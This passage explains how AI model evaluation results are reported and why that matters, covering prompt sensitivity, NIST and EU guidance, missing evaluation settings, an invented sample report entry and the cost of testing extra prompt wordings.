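Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that a statistical analysis, and therefore its error bars, may not account for the random or systematic variation that changing the prompt format may introduce. The draft also recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the averages.

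The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and have evaluators measure this variation by rewording prompts and running each task several times. They base this on their tests of 14 leading models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The agents often coped with real technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they come from a limited set of benchmarks. Still, the findings suggest that prompt sensitivity isn't confined to the small, old models studied in much of the literature.

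In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the network's guide. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. A score from a single prompt is weak evidence of external validity if users will phrase their requests in many ways. Others can hardly reproduce a result without the full prompt.

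### How often the details are missing

Published results fall far short of these guidelines. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric was reported with a minimal set of settings: the temperature and token limit, plus a few more for agents. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations.

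The prompt text isn't among the required settings, so this figure doesn't show how often prompts are missing. It may also overstate how much developers leave out, because the researchers drew on leaderboards, evaluation software and community submissions, and a setting reported only in a technical report may not have reached their database. But where they had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained on average 0 percent of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6 percent.

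Missing settings matter most when results disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organizations reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, but readers can't tell which ones without the settings. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare.

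### A sample report entry

The invented entry below gives the information a reader would need to judge the ten-prompt result from earlier in this section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Example-8B-Instruct, release of June 3, 2026, with a checksum of the weights; run locally at 16-bit precision |
| Questions | 500 multiple-choice science questions, version 1.2, all included |
| Prompts | Ten instructions by three authors, fixed before testing; full text attached, including spacing |
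| Template | The model's own chat template, with the default system prompt removed |
| Solved examples | Three from outside the test set, attached in the order used; the same for every prompt |
| Decoding | Greedy, one answer per question, at most 2,000 tokens |
| Grader | A program that reads the letter after "Answer:"; a person checked 100 replies and found one error |
| Refusals | 4 of 5,000 replies, counted as wrong |
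| Budget | 5,000 answers and 1.5 million output tokens; no tuning |
| Result | Mean 70 percent, standard error 2.4 points; lowest prompt 63, highest 77 |
| Claim supported | With its own template and three examples, the model answers about 70 percent of questions like these under ordinary wording |

Readers can tell from the last line what kind of claim the evaluator is making. She did no tuning, so the entry doesn't support a claim about the most the model can do. The highest score, 77 percent, describes only these runs because she didn't retest that prompt on new questions. Readers who disagree with one of her choices can work out how much it matters. For example, her decision to count refusals as wrong could change the mean by less than 0.1 points.

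For an agent task, the entry would also need the harness and its version, the tools, the rules for shortening the history, and the limits on time and spending.

### When more prompts are worth the cost

Recording these details takes little extra work, since the software needs most of them to run the test. Publishing them can be risky, because prompts that draw out dangerous abilities could help an attacker, and test questions may end up in the training data of later models. In those cases, the evaluator can give the full record to an auditor and publish only a description.

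Running more prompts can be expensive. Testing ten wordings on 500 questions in the design with eight conditions would take 40,000 answers. Giving each question one random wording in each condition would cut this to 4,000. These savings matter even more for agents. The cheapest of ARC Prize's Astra runs cost about $17,000, so repeating it with ten prompts would cost around $170,000. Using a different prompt for each game would add almost nothing to the cost of one run, but the estimate would be rough if there were few games.

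The benefit of testing more prompts depends on how much the prompt changes the score. When Hua and colleagues used a model to grade Gemma-2's answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation between templates was only 0.5 points. In the example with 500 questions, that would raise the standard error from 2.05 to 2.1 points, so fixing the grader would be a much better use of money than testing nine more prompts. A pilot of 100 questions with a few very different prompts can show whether any of them breaks the model's answers, but it is too small to detect a difference of 1 or 2 points.

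Extra prompts are most valuable when a decision depends on a narrow margin. Suppose a developer has promised additional safeguards for any model that scores above 75 percent on a test of a dangerous ability, and the measured score is 70. With one prompt, the score is 1.1 standard errors below the threshold, which is little reassurance. With ten prompts, the mean score is 2.1 standard errors below it. But if the threshold concerns what a determined attacker could get from the model, the mean is the wrong summary. The model scored 77 with the best of the ten prompts, and the developer would need to test that prompt on new questions before deciding that the model is below the threshold.
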